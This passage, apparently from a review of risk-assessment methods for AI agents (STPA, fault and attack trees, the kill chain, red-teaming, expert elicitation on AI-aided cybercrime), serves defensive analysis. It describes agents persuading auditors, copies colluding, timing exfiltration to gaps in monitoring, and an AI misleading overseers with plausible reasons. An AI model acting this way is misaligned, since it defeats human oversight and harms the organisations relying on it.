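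Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical agent that runs experiments on confidential code inside an AI company. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so a weaker but trusted model, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor all check its work. In one resulting scenario, no component fails, but the safety team detects an attempt to send code outside the company and delays the shutdown because an important project is due. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades the auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious. This requires a channel through which the agent can address the auditor and an auditor who is open to persuasion. Mylius also notes that the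 second copy of the agent might collude with the first, which is another reason not to count two checks as independent when both rely on the same model.

A fault tree could include any of these scenarios, but only if the analyst had already thought of them. STPA's questions make that more likely, though it is hard to say by how much. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same setting, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed the same causes. The best practical evidence comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the judgement about preventing incidents was made in hindsight and concerned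 the reliability of online services. Mylius recommends a trial on a real AI company's system, which would be a better test.

STPA also produces no probabilities. Mylius defends this by arguing that numbers can mislead when an event has no precedent. But a developer cannot compare a list of unsafe commands with a risk threshold, so STPA can help identify scenarios for a risk model but not estimate how likely they are.

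Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, to write a set of prompts about how AI can disturb each part of a control loop. They note that an AI system may be both controller and controlled, as when the server agent controls the servers while staff control the agent. In STAMP, people lose control whenever a system leaves its safe limits, even briefly, so "loss of control" covers far more than it does in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The paper covers a simple control loop and mostly leaves for later cases with several agents, systems that improve themselves or no single controller. Most scenarios of replication and rogue deployment involve at least one of these, so the prompts currently suit ordinary deployments better than extreme risks.

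### What nuclear power learned

The nuclear industry was the first to combine fault trees and event trees on a large scale, in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the disputed government study that Kaplan and Garrick were responding to. The study used event trees to trace what could follow an initial fault, such as a broken coolant pipe, and fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system in the sequence would fail.

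The most influential criticism of the study came in 1978, when a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates, and it could not say whether those estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

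The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March. It resulted from a combination of equipment failures and human errors. According to Touzet and colleagues, the older analysis of fixed accidents had struggled to predict such combinations, while the new methods were well suited to model them. The accident made probabilistic analysis much more influential. It supported tracing combinations of small failures, although one accident could not show that the estimated probabilities were right.

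In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of five American nuclear plants. It used formal expert panels where data were missing and carried uncertainty through the whole calculation, so its results were ranges. For people assessing AI agents, this history suggests that a model of how accidents happen can be useful long before its probabilities deserve much trust, and that a narrow range around a poorly supported number can discredit the rest of the work.

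Nuclear analysts now also separate three levels of result: how often the reactor core is damaged, how likely radioactive material is to escape, and how much harm is done to people and the environment outside the plant. For the server agent, the equivalents would be a copy getting out, the copies persisting, and patients dying. Published tests of agents mostly provide evidence for the first level.

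### Why industries also keep fixed requirements

Industries kept fixed requirements even as their probability estimates improved. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine the two. A reactor design must be shown on paper to withstand a set of specified accidents, known as design basis accidents. In one of them, the reactor suddenly loses coolant while the worst single failure occurs in its safety systems, and the emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. The result is pass or fail, and the designer cannot avoid the test by arguing that the accident is unlikely. Similarly, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate the probability of large losses every day, but regulators also require them to show that they would survive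 a specified recession.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as a measurement or a test. Nobody can verify the probability of a very rare accident in this way, so such probabilities do not count towards certification. Submarine engineers still use them for new technology without a track record, as in a study of fires in lithium-ion batteries.

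Each approach makes up for a weakness in the other. A reactor that can survive a broken pipe remains safe even if the estimated probability of a break was 42 times too low. But a fixed requirement covers only the accidents on the list. A probabilistic study can examine thousands of sequences, including combinations that no rule covers, and show where an extra safeguard would reduce the risk most.

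Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both, and that the probability of some harms must be zero. They say current AI cannot guarantee this because general-purpose models can behave in too many ways for anyone to list every possible accident, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can stage a catastrophic loss of control as a test. They conclude that research into provably safe AI is urgent. Zero seems a higher standard than the other industries meet, since a reactor that passes every test has been shown to survive only the accidents in those tests. A more modest option available now is to set fixed requirements for the system around the model. For example, a company can require that the server agent has no permission to read its own model files, and an outside tester can check the settings. This is weaker than a guarantee from physics, because permission systems are also software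 and an agent may find a flaw in them.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to agents

In probabilistic risk assessment, which WASH-1400 introduced to reactors, analysts build trees of events and attach probabilities and consequences to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI with three changes.

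Their first change is to how assessors find scenarios. Assessors work through a classification of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access and tools, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. With the server agent, they might hold its skills constant and imagine that it received an unlimited cloud budget. They also look for harm from competence, such as an agent that spreads to avoid being shut down, and from incompetence, such as an agent that starts thousands of copies because of a faulty health check. Security-minded analysts can easily neglect harm from incompetence, while quality testers can easily neglect harm from competence.

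The second change is to follow each path all the way from the system to people, forwards with event trees and backwards with fault trees. Along the way assessors consider how a harm might grow or change as it moves through society, for instance because many hospitals use the same supplier. The basic calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

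The third change replaces exact numbers with broad bands. Aviation standards can require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can support such a figure for an agent. Wisakanto and colleagues instead use nine bands of likelihood, from more than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six levels of severity. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors write down the evidence and assumptions for every estimate. Assessors working in a team first make their estimates separately, then discuss large disagreements and keep the highest estimate they can justify.

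Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but an assessor who ignores the dependence between steps could still choose the wrong band. In the invented event tree, hidden capability raised the result from about 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 160, more than a factor of ten. The formula avoids this error only if assessors actually estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, as the framework specifies.

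Its headline result is the highest risk level of any single scenario, which prevents one severe danger from disappearing in an average. But this maximum is the same for one scenario with a 1% chance of catastrophe as for ten, even though ten independent ones have a combined chance of almost 10%. Readers therefore also need the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios at each level.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may get different results, that ready-made examples can narrow what people imagine, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. At publication, their tool was an early version in its first user tests. Reviewers from high-risk industries liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. Their approval suggests the process is sensible but does not show that the estimates are accurate.

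### Can these methods describe a system that plans?

Some researchers doubt that methods designed for component failures can work for AI at all. Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional hazard analysis has succeeded mainly with systems that behave predictably and do not learn. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a model, unlike an electricity network, is hard to divide into parts whose failure rates an engineer could combine, and that a capable system can discover ways to fail that no one has included in a diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

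This is a good objection to assigning failure rates to the inside of a model, but a weaker one to using the diagrams. Wisakanto and colleagues keep fault and event trees in their own framework. A branch in a tree can represent a decision as well as a stuck valve. For example, Touzet and colleagues draw a tree for a disinformation campaign against an election, and most of its events are deliberate actions by people or AI systems.

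Planning does change the probabilities, however. If a network has 100 possible ways out, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, a random fault that hits one of them gets through 1% of the time. An agent that can check all of them and choose an open one gets through about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fault tree can represent this with an OR gate that has 100 inputs, but the analyst has to realise that the agent will search and know all 100 routes. The probabilities can also change with experience. Touzet and colleagues describe attackers who send fraudulent emails and use their first 100 failures to design the 101st attempt. A success rate estimated from the early attempts would then be too low.

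STPA handles part of this better, because a rule that the agent must not send confidential data outside the company applies to every route, including those nobody has listed. But the company still needs safeguards on specific routes to enforce the rule, and somebody has to draw the diagram of who controls what. Mylius began with hazards from an existing threat model, so the analysis may share that model's gaps.

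The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Fault trees, event trees and failure rates work well for the agent's surroundings, such as alarms, account checks and staff response times, because a company can test these repeatedly and record the results. The agent's own choices need different assumptions. If the agent may be working against its operator, it is safer to assume that it will look for the weakest safeguard, as a human attacker would.

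## Methods from security, where the agent is treated as an adversary

Security analysts assume that an opponent chooses where and when a system fails. This changes the estimates of risk as well as the methods.

### When failure is a choice

In the server example, suppose again that one small team answers the transfer alarm and carries out shutdowns. The team is away on 5% of days, and both safeguards work perfectly on the rest. A faulty program that starts copying the agent's files on a random day gets past both by chance, 5% of the time. An agent that is trying to get out can look for common-cause failures like this one. If it can read the staff calendar, it can wait for a day when the team is away and get past both safeguards every time.

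A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety against an adversary. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes three attempts by one group to break into a network over seven months, all of which the defenders stopped. In December they blocked a malicious file and found that it exploited a software flaw against which they had no defence. In March the intruders used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, and the defences that had worked in December missed it. Other defences stopped the attempt, so a count of blocked attempts would have shown a perfect record but not how much had changed.

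### Attack trees

An attack tree uses the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, but the top of the tree is an attacker's goal and the branches are ways to reach it. In the example from Schneier (1999), *Attack Trees*, the goal is to open a safe, and a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange a faulty installation. The analyst gives each basic step a value, such as its cost. The cost at an AND gate is the sum of the costs below it, and the cost at an OR gate is the lowest of them, because the attacker will choose the cheapest option.

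In Schneier's invented figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them.

For an agent, hours of skilled human work may be a better measure than money. The following figures for the server agent are also invented.

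| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the model files | 4 |
| Get past the alarm: stop it from sounding | 20 |
| Get past the alarm: send the files while nobody is on duty | 1 |
| Get a cloud account: pass the identity check | 40 |
| Get a cloud account: find a key to an existing one | 3 |

The fastest route takes 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 hours. Making the identity check ten times harder doesn't change this. If the company clears away stray keys, so that finding one takes 60 hours, the fastest route goes through the identity check and takes 45 hours. A stricter identity check is worth paying for only after that change. Testers can also give each row to an agent as a task. The analyst can add a second value, such as the chance that somebody notices, and look for the fastest route that is unlikely to be detected.

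The attacker determines which branches of an attack tree matter. Schneier remarks that a system's owner can usually ignore bribery and blackmail if the expected attackers are bored graduate students, but that organised criminals will risk prison. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent from any attack, but the agent would need a human helper to carry a disk out of the building. Touzet and colleagues complain that assessments based on capability alone often leave out how attackers behave and which targets they pick.

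An attack tree can be incomplete in the same way as a fault tree. Schneier recommends passing it to someone else to add more attacks, and repeating this for months if necessary.

### The kill chain

A kill chain describes the phases of a single intrusion in order. Hutchins and colleagues at the defence company Lockheed Martin took the term from American military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases. Each phase could be the basis for a test of an agent.

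| Phase | What the intruder does | What a tester could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies a target | Can the agent work out who runs a company's servers? |
| Weaponisation | Packages malicious code in a file | Can it produce a working file for a test machine? |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | Do staff in an exercise open its message? |
| Exploitation | Makes the code run | Does the code run on an up-to-date machine? |
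| Installation | Leaves a way back in | Does the access survive a restart? |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to the outside | Does the channel stay open behind a firewall? |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or alters data, or moves to other machines | Can the agent find and copy a marked file? |

An intruder has to get through every phase, so blocking any one phase stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage if defenders learn from each attempt faster than the attackers adapt.

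That conclusion is less comforting when the agent already works inside the company. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and studied how outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They point out that an agent with authorised access doesn't need to research a target or break in. Most of the chain is then already complete, and defenders have lost the chance to stop the agent in the earlier phases. Bollinger and colleagues also doubt that an AI system would follow a fixed order of phases. The kill chain is therefore a better model of a criminal using an agent to attack from outside than of a rogue deployment.

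Testing every phase of a cyberattack equally would waste effort, because AI help with an easy step changes little. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) assembles representative attack chains based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It then uses data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages where AI could make the most difference, and focuses its tests there.

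### A catalogue of what attackers do

MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that it describes as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue lists tactics, an attacker's immediate aims, such as stealing passwords, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. The October version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 finer sub-techniques for company networks. The list breaks the worry that "AI will hack companies" into several hundred specific acts that testers can stage and defenders can watch for. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, point to the kill chain and ATT&CK as sources of steps for scenarios, which experts can then estimate step by step.

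However, skill at single techniques can be a poor guide to danger. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified 13,873 actions by the holders of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misusing its model Claude in cyber operations. Most of them wanted help with preparation, including the 69% who used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The operation with the highest risk score, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, involved 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk cases each involved about as many. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built a scaffold in which Claude carried out the steps and connected them by itself. Testers who examine techniques one at a time would miss this ability, so some also run agents through whole attacks on simulated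 networks.

ATT&CK had no entry for such orchestration when Guru and colleagues wrote in June. MITRE revises the catalogue often. In April it split the tactic of evading defences into two, and in October it added techniques that involve AI. But a catalogue of observed attacks can add a new kind of attack only after someone has observed it. The sample of banned accounts has a similar gap, because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

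### The agent as an insider

An insider is somebody with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who might misuse it. Insider-threat analysis starts from what each role can access. The analyst works out the worst a person in that role could do and who would notice. A payroll clerk who can both add employees and approve payments can pay somebody who does not exist, so many firms give the two tasks to different people. A company can likewise ask whether the AI agent that manages its servers can both change them and edit the logs that record the changes.

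Bollinger and colleagues recommend asking whether an agent's authorised actions are proportionate to its assigned task, since the usual signs of a break-in don't help when the agent already has access. For example, a backup during office hours is normal, but the same backup sent to an outside server at three in the morning should be checked. In one of their scenarios, a defence ministry gives an AI system access to its supply records and purchasing. Over six months, the system reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats and gives its overseers plausible reasons, and the ministry discovers the shortages during a war.

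Investigators can't examine an agent's debts, grievances or associates, as they would a person's, because it has none. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking at its lineage instead: who trained it, how they did so, and what its deployment allowed. A thousand copies of one model may also share the same flaw, whereas one employee's dishonesty is little evidence about the other employees. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a copy inside a company could collude with a copy outside it.

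Assessors can sort evidence about an agent by means, motive and opportunity, as criminal investigators do with evidence about a suspect.

| | Question about the agent | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Could it carry out the harmful steps? | Capability evaluations | A failed test may only reflect poor tools or prompts |
| Motive | Would it try? | Propensity evaluations, training history, what it has done unprompted | Behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use |
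| Opportunity | Would its deployment let it succeed? | Permissions, network access, monitoring, staff response times | Somebody can change a setting in minutes |

The triad of means, motive and opportunity closely matches Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control, and METR uses it to assess agents inside AI companies. Deliberate harm requires all three elements, so strong evidence against any one of them is enough to rule it out. For years developers could argue that their models lacked the means, because the models were not capable enough. That argument fails as models improve, and the case for safety then has to rest on motive or opportunity. Opportunity is what a company can inspect and change most directly. Evidence about motive is the weakest, so a cautious assessor assumes a motive, as in Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, and checks whether a lack of means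 or opportunity still rules out the harm. If it does not, the safety case depends entirely on evidence that the agent has no motive.

### Red-teaming and the worst case

In red-teaming, a team plays the attacker and looks for the most damaging result it can achieve. With agents, the team may attack the system itself or instruct an agent to pursue a harmful goal in a closed test environment. Ordinary tests measure how often something goes wrong in typical use, but a red team's success rate is not a probability of harm, because the team is searching for the worst case. If one attempt in 500 makes the server agent leak its files, an attacker who records that attempt and repeats it may succeed much more often than 1 time in 500.

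A successful attack shows that a route exists for somebody with the team's skill, time and access. It does not show that an agent would take this route in real use. A failed attack, like a failed capability test, is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how good the team was. Let *p* be the assessor's probability, before the test, that a usable route exists, and *d* the probability that the team would find it if it did. After a failure, the probability that a route exists is:

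p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a flaw, and a red team has a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 29%. With a weak team that has only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 47%. A second team as good as the first, using different methods, would lower the 29% to 14% if it also found nothing, but a second team that repeated the first one's attempts would leave it at 29%. A report that a red team found nothing is therefore of little use without some estimate of how likely the team was to find a flaw. Testers can roughly estimate this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, though unknown flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones.

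The estimate also holds only for attackers no more skilled than the team, so the team's failure is weak evidence that a more skilled future model would also fail.

A failed attack can show how close it came to succeeding, as the blocked December intrusion did. Hutchins and colleagues argue that unsuccessful intrusions deserve as much study as successful ones. Similarly, when a single safeguard has stopped a red team, the testers can switch it off and see whether anything else would have stopped the attack.

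### Does an adversary need goals?

Calling an AI system a threat actor seems to assume that it has goals. Bollinger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They accept that AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, and cite critics who compare some AI safety research to the exaggerated claims made in the 1970s about apes' command of language. One of their experts said scientists have not yet established whether current systems have goals in the way people do.

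The objection does not apply when a criminal directs the agent, because the criminal supplies the goal. For an agent acting alone, Bollinger and colleagues reply that their method needs only information about behaviour. Another of their experts said that nobody can detect a goal, only what a system does. The researchers use the Diamond Model, which describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, and still works when analysts know little about one of the four. Investigators who find an agent renting computers without permission can trace the accounts and stop the payments before anyone knows why the agent rented them.

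Guru and colleagues reached a similar position for practical reasons. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero whenever one factor is zero. If an inexperienced user accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program with an AI tool, the formula would score the risk as zero because the user has no harmful intent. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead, so such cases still score above zero. The resulting scores rank cases by how much attention they deserve, but do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

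The reply is convincing for detection and for worst-case estimates. Taking the easiest branch of an attack tree assumes only that the agent tries several routes and keeps the one that works. A chess program searches among moves in the same way, and no one has to settle what goals it has. The reply is less convincing for likelihood, because how often an agent would try to escape, and what it would do afterwards, depend on something very like a goal. Bollinger and colleagues' own profile of a power-seeking agent lists the agent's intent as preserving its goals.

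Treating the agent as a rational opponent can also lead analysts to look in the wrong places. One of the experts suggested that the first rogue systems may behave strangely, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data, and cited a real AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository. An analyst who watches only the weakest barrier could miss such behaviour, so the accident methods remain necessary even when analysts suspect the agent. Bollinger and colleagues could not test their framework on a confirmed case of a rogue AI because they knew of none when they published it in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

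## Putting probabilities on a scenario

Before putting a number on a scenario, an assessor has to decide what the number will measure. "The risk of ransomware" could mean the chance of at least one attack next year, the number of successful attacks or the money that victims lose. The assessor also has to decide which attackers and victims to count. Experts who define the risk differently will give different estimates even if they agree about the facts.

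The assessor then splits the quantity into parts that people can estimate, asks experts about each part, turns their answers into probability distributions, combines these by simulation and reports the result as a range. For cybercrime, the quantity can be the expected loss per year, which splits into four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

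This split separates two ways AI could make things worse. It could help existing criminals succeed more often, or bring in people who would not otherwise have tried.

### What experts read into a benchmark score

In March 2025 Murray and colleagues applied part of this procedure to a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The scenario has six parts: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chance that deceptive emails to staff get them into the company's systems, the chance that they develop and deploy working malware, the chance that they then steal data or money or collect a ransom, and the damage. The researchers estimated only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group had unrestricted use of an AI model.

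The evidence about AI came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that rates difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The organisers picked five exercises that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed with its malware if that were the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. Professional forecasters from another study estimated the likelihood without AI at 25%.

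The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method for collecting expert judgement. Each expert first writes down an estimate alone, which stops a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. The experts then see each other's figures, discuss their reasons and revise their own estimates. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to reach agreement. Finally, the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

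The organisers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. The experts worked in two separate groups. Seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The table averages the final estimates of the remaining five.

| Hardest exercise the AI model can solve | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
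|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The leading AI models of the time reliably solved exercises that take up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues estimated a 30–35% chance of success with help from these models, and a 40–65% chance with help from a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

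The average of 58% for the hardest exercise is misleading, because no expert gave a figure between 38% and 70%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises isolate single problems, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. More exercises of the same kind would not settle this, because the groups disagree about what the scores mean. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform a realistic task with and without AI.

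The experts also discussed the problem within two separate groups, so their five estimates are not independent. Both experts in Group B ended at exactly 38%, possibly because the same argument persuaded them both. Participants had only 15 minutes for each exercise, and some felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty nudged their estimates upwards. Solving time is also an imperfect guide. Group A gave a slightly lower figure for the two-hour exercise than for the 42-minute one, and one member explained that the longer exercise was more tedious but needed less creativity.

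### Nine models of cybercrime

The research organisation SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state espionage unit that steals missile designs. The other models cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

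The steps of each attack come from the 14 tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. SaferAI decided against full attack trees because data about specific networks is scarce and experts would have had too many branches to estimate. The coarser steps are easier to fill in, but an expert asked about "spreading through the network" has to average over several attempts and methods in their head.

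The team considered two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that an AI model has to find, exploit or repair. The best results at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Several of the scenarios start with a deceptive email, but neither benchmark tests deception, so the experts had to guess at that skill from hacking scores.

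The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one risk model, ransomware against small firms, and even that required 50 estimates from each person, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total losses calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones. The estimated losses in the other eight models may therefore be too low.

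The experts gave four figures for each factor: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The stated confidence matters because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, the ranges they give with 80% confidence contain the true value about 80% of the time. An organiser can check calibration on questions whose answers are already known, but not on how much a future AI model will help a ransomware gang, because nobody knows the answer.

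Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who take disagreement seriously should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to adjust their confidence sensibly and others hardly at all. The check measures only consistency within the group, so the whole group could still be wrong.

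### The ransomware model, worked through

The model of ransomware against small firms covers gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000. SaferAI first estimated each factor for gangs without useful AI.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
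|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Get the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
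| Encrypt the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Receive a ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Even the count of ten gangs rests on several estimates. The team started from about 700 ransomware groups and individuals, assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, and then narrowed these down by the size of their victims (keeping 40%), the use of both theft and encryption (40%) and how they gain access (29%). An error in any of these shares carries through to the final loss estimate.

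With the most likely values, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of reaching encryption. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times and collect about 38 ransoms, worth about $3.8 million in total. This total excludes the victims' recovery costs, which the risk model estimates separately.

The factors are less independent than they look in the table. One of the team's estimates of the number of attempts divided known successes, about 3.5 per gang member per year, by a success rate of about 10%, which gives 350 attempts for a gang of ten. With the table's 6.4%, the same method would give almost 550. Multiplying attempts by the success rate gives 35 successful attacks either way, so that number is better supported than the attempts or the success rate alone. Correcting the success rate without also correcting the number of attempts would make the estimate worse.

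### From twelve ranges to one

Each factor in the table has a wide range. If every factor takes its low value, all the gangs together collect one ransom every 80 years, and if every factor takes its high value, they collect about 4,300 a year. Neither figure is a useful bound, because twelve separate factors are very unlikely to all be low or all be high.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by trying many combinations of values. The analyst fits a distribution to each factor, so that values near the best guess come up often and extreme ones rarely. A computer then draws one value for every factor, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst reports the spread of the results as the range. A rough calculation with the inputs above, treating the factors as independent, puts the middle 90% of results somewhere between a handful of ransoms and a few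 hundred.

The most likely values also don't multiply to the average result. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution called PERT, whose mean depends on its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If, for simplicity, the low and high values in the table are used as *a* and *b*, the mean number of gangs is 13.5 rather than 10, because the range extends much further above 10 than below it. Doing the same for every factor gives an average of roughly 55 ransoms a year instead of 38.

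SaferAI draws each set of values from the answers of a single expert, chosen at random. An expert who expects AI to help with one step often expects it to help with the others too, and mixing answers from different people would lose this pattern and make the final range too narrow. Using one expert at a time also keeps disagreement between groups of experts visible in the result, whereas averaging would have combined the two groups in the March study into a single estimate of 58%.

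### What AI adds

To add AI, SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark scores are at the top. Arrows run from them to the number of gangs, their attempts, the steps and the damage, so setting a higher score changes all of these together. If *B* is the benchmark score and s₁ to sₙ are the steps, the chance of a successful attack is:

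P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

The shared score accounts for some of the dependence between steps that can make an event tree misleading, but not for abilities the benchmark doesn't measure. The network also treats every step as either a success or a failure, so a noisy break-in that alerts the defenders counts the same as a silent one.

In seven of the nine risk models, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without it. The largest relative increase was in the scenario where an amateur uses AI to write personalised emails and research targets. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor accounted for the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

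Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the fall arises because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attackers without AI. Suppose an estimator keeps a best guess of 10 gangs but gives a range of 7 to 13 instead of 1 to 40. The mean drops from 13.5 to 10, which cuts the estimated losses by about a quarter. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

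The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Even a gang that never failed at any step up to encryption would succeed only about 16 times as often as in the table, while the number of gangs has no such limit. For a scenario like this one, evidence about how many people AI would draw into crime may be more useful than another test of hacking skill.

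### When the agent is the actor

Both studies model people who use AI. If an agent acts against its operator, several of their inputs no longer make sense.

| Input for human attackers | Why it fails for an agent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | There is no group to count | Number of agent runs in which the harmful step is possible |
| Attempts per group | Staff time and the need for income do not limit an agent | How often an agent tries the step when it can |
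| Losses without AI | The scenario cannot happen without the agent | None, so the assessor has to estimate the risk itself instead of an increase |
| Crime statistics | They describe human criminals | Company logs, incidents and tests |

The chance of success at each step and the damage still have to be estimated, although the relevant defences now include the operator's monitoring and access limits. The lack of a baseline of past cases is a serious problem. SaferAI could start from known crimes and estimate how AI changes them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a kind of attack that has never occurred is a different problem, and that wholly new threats need another approach.

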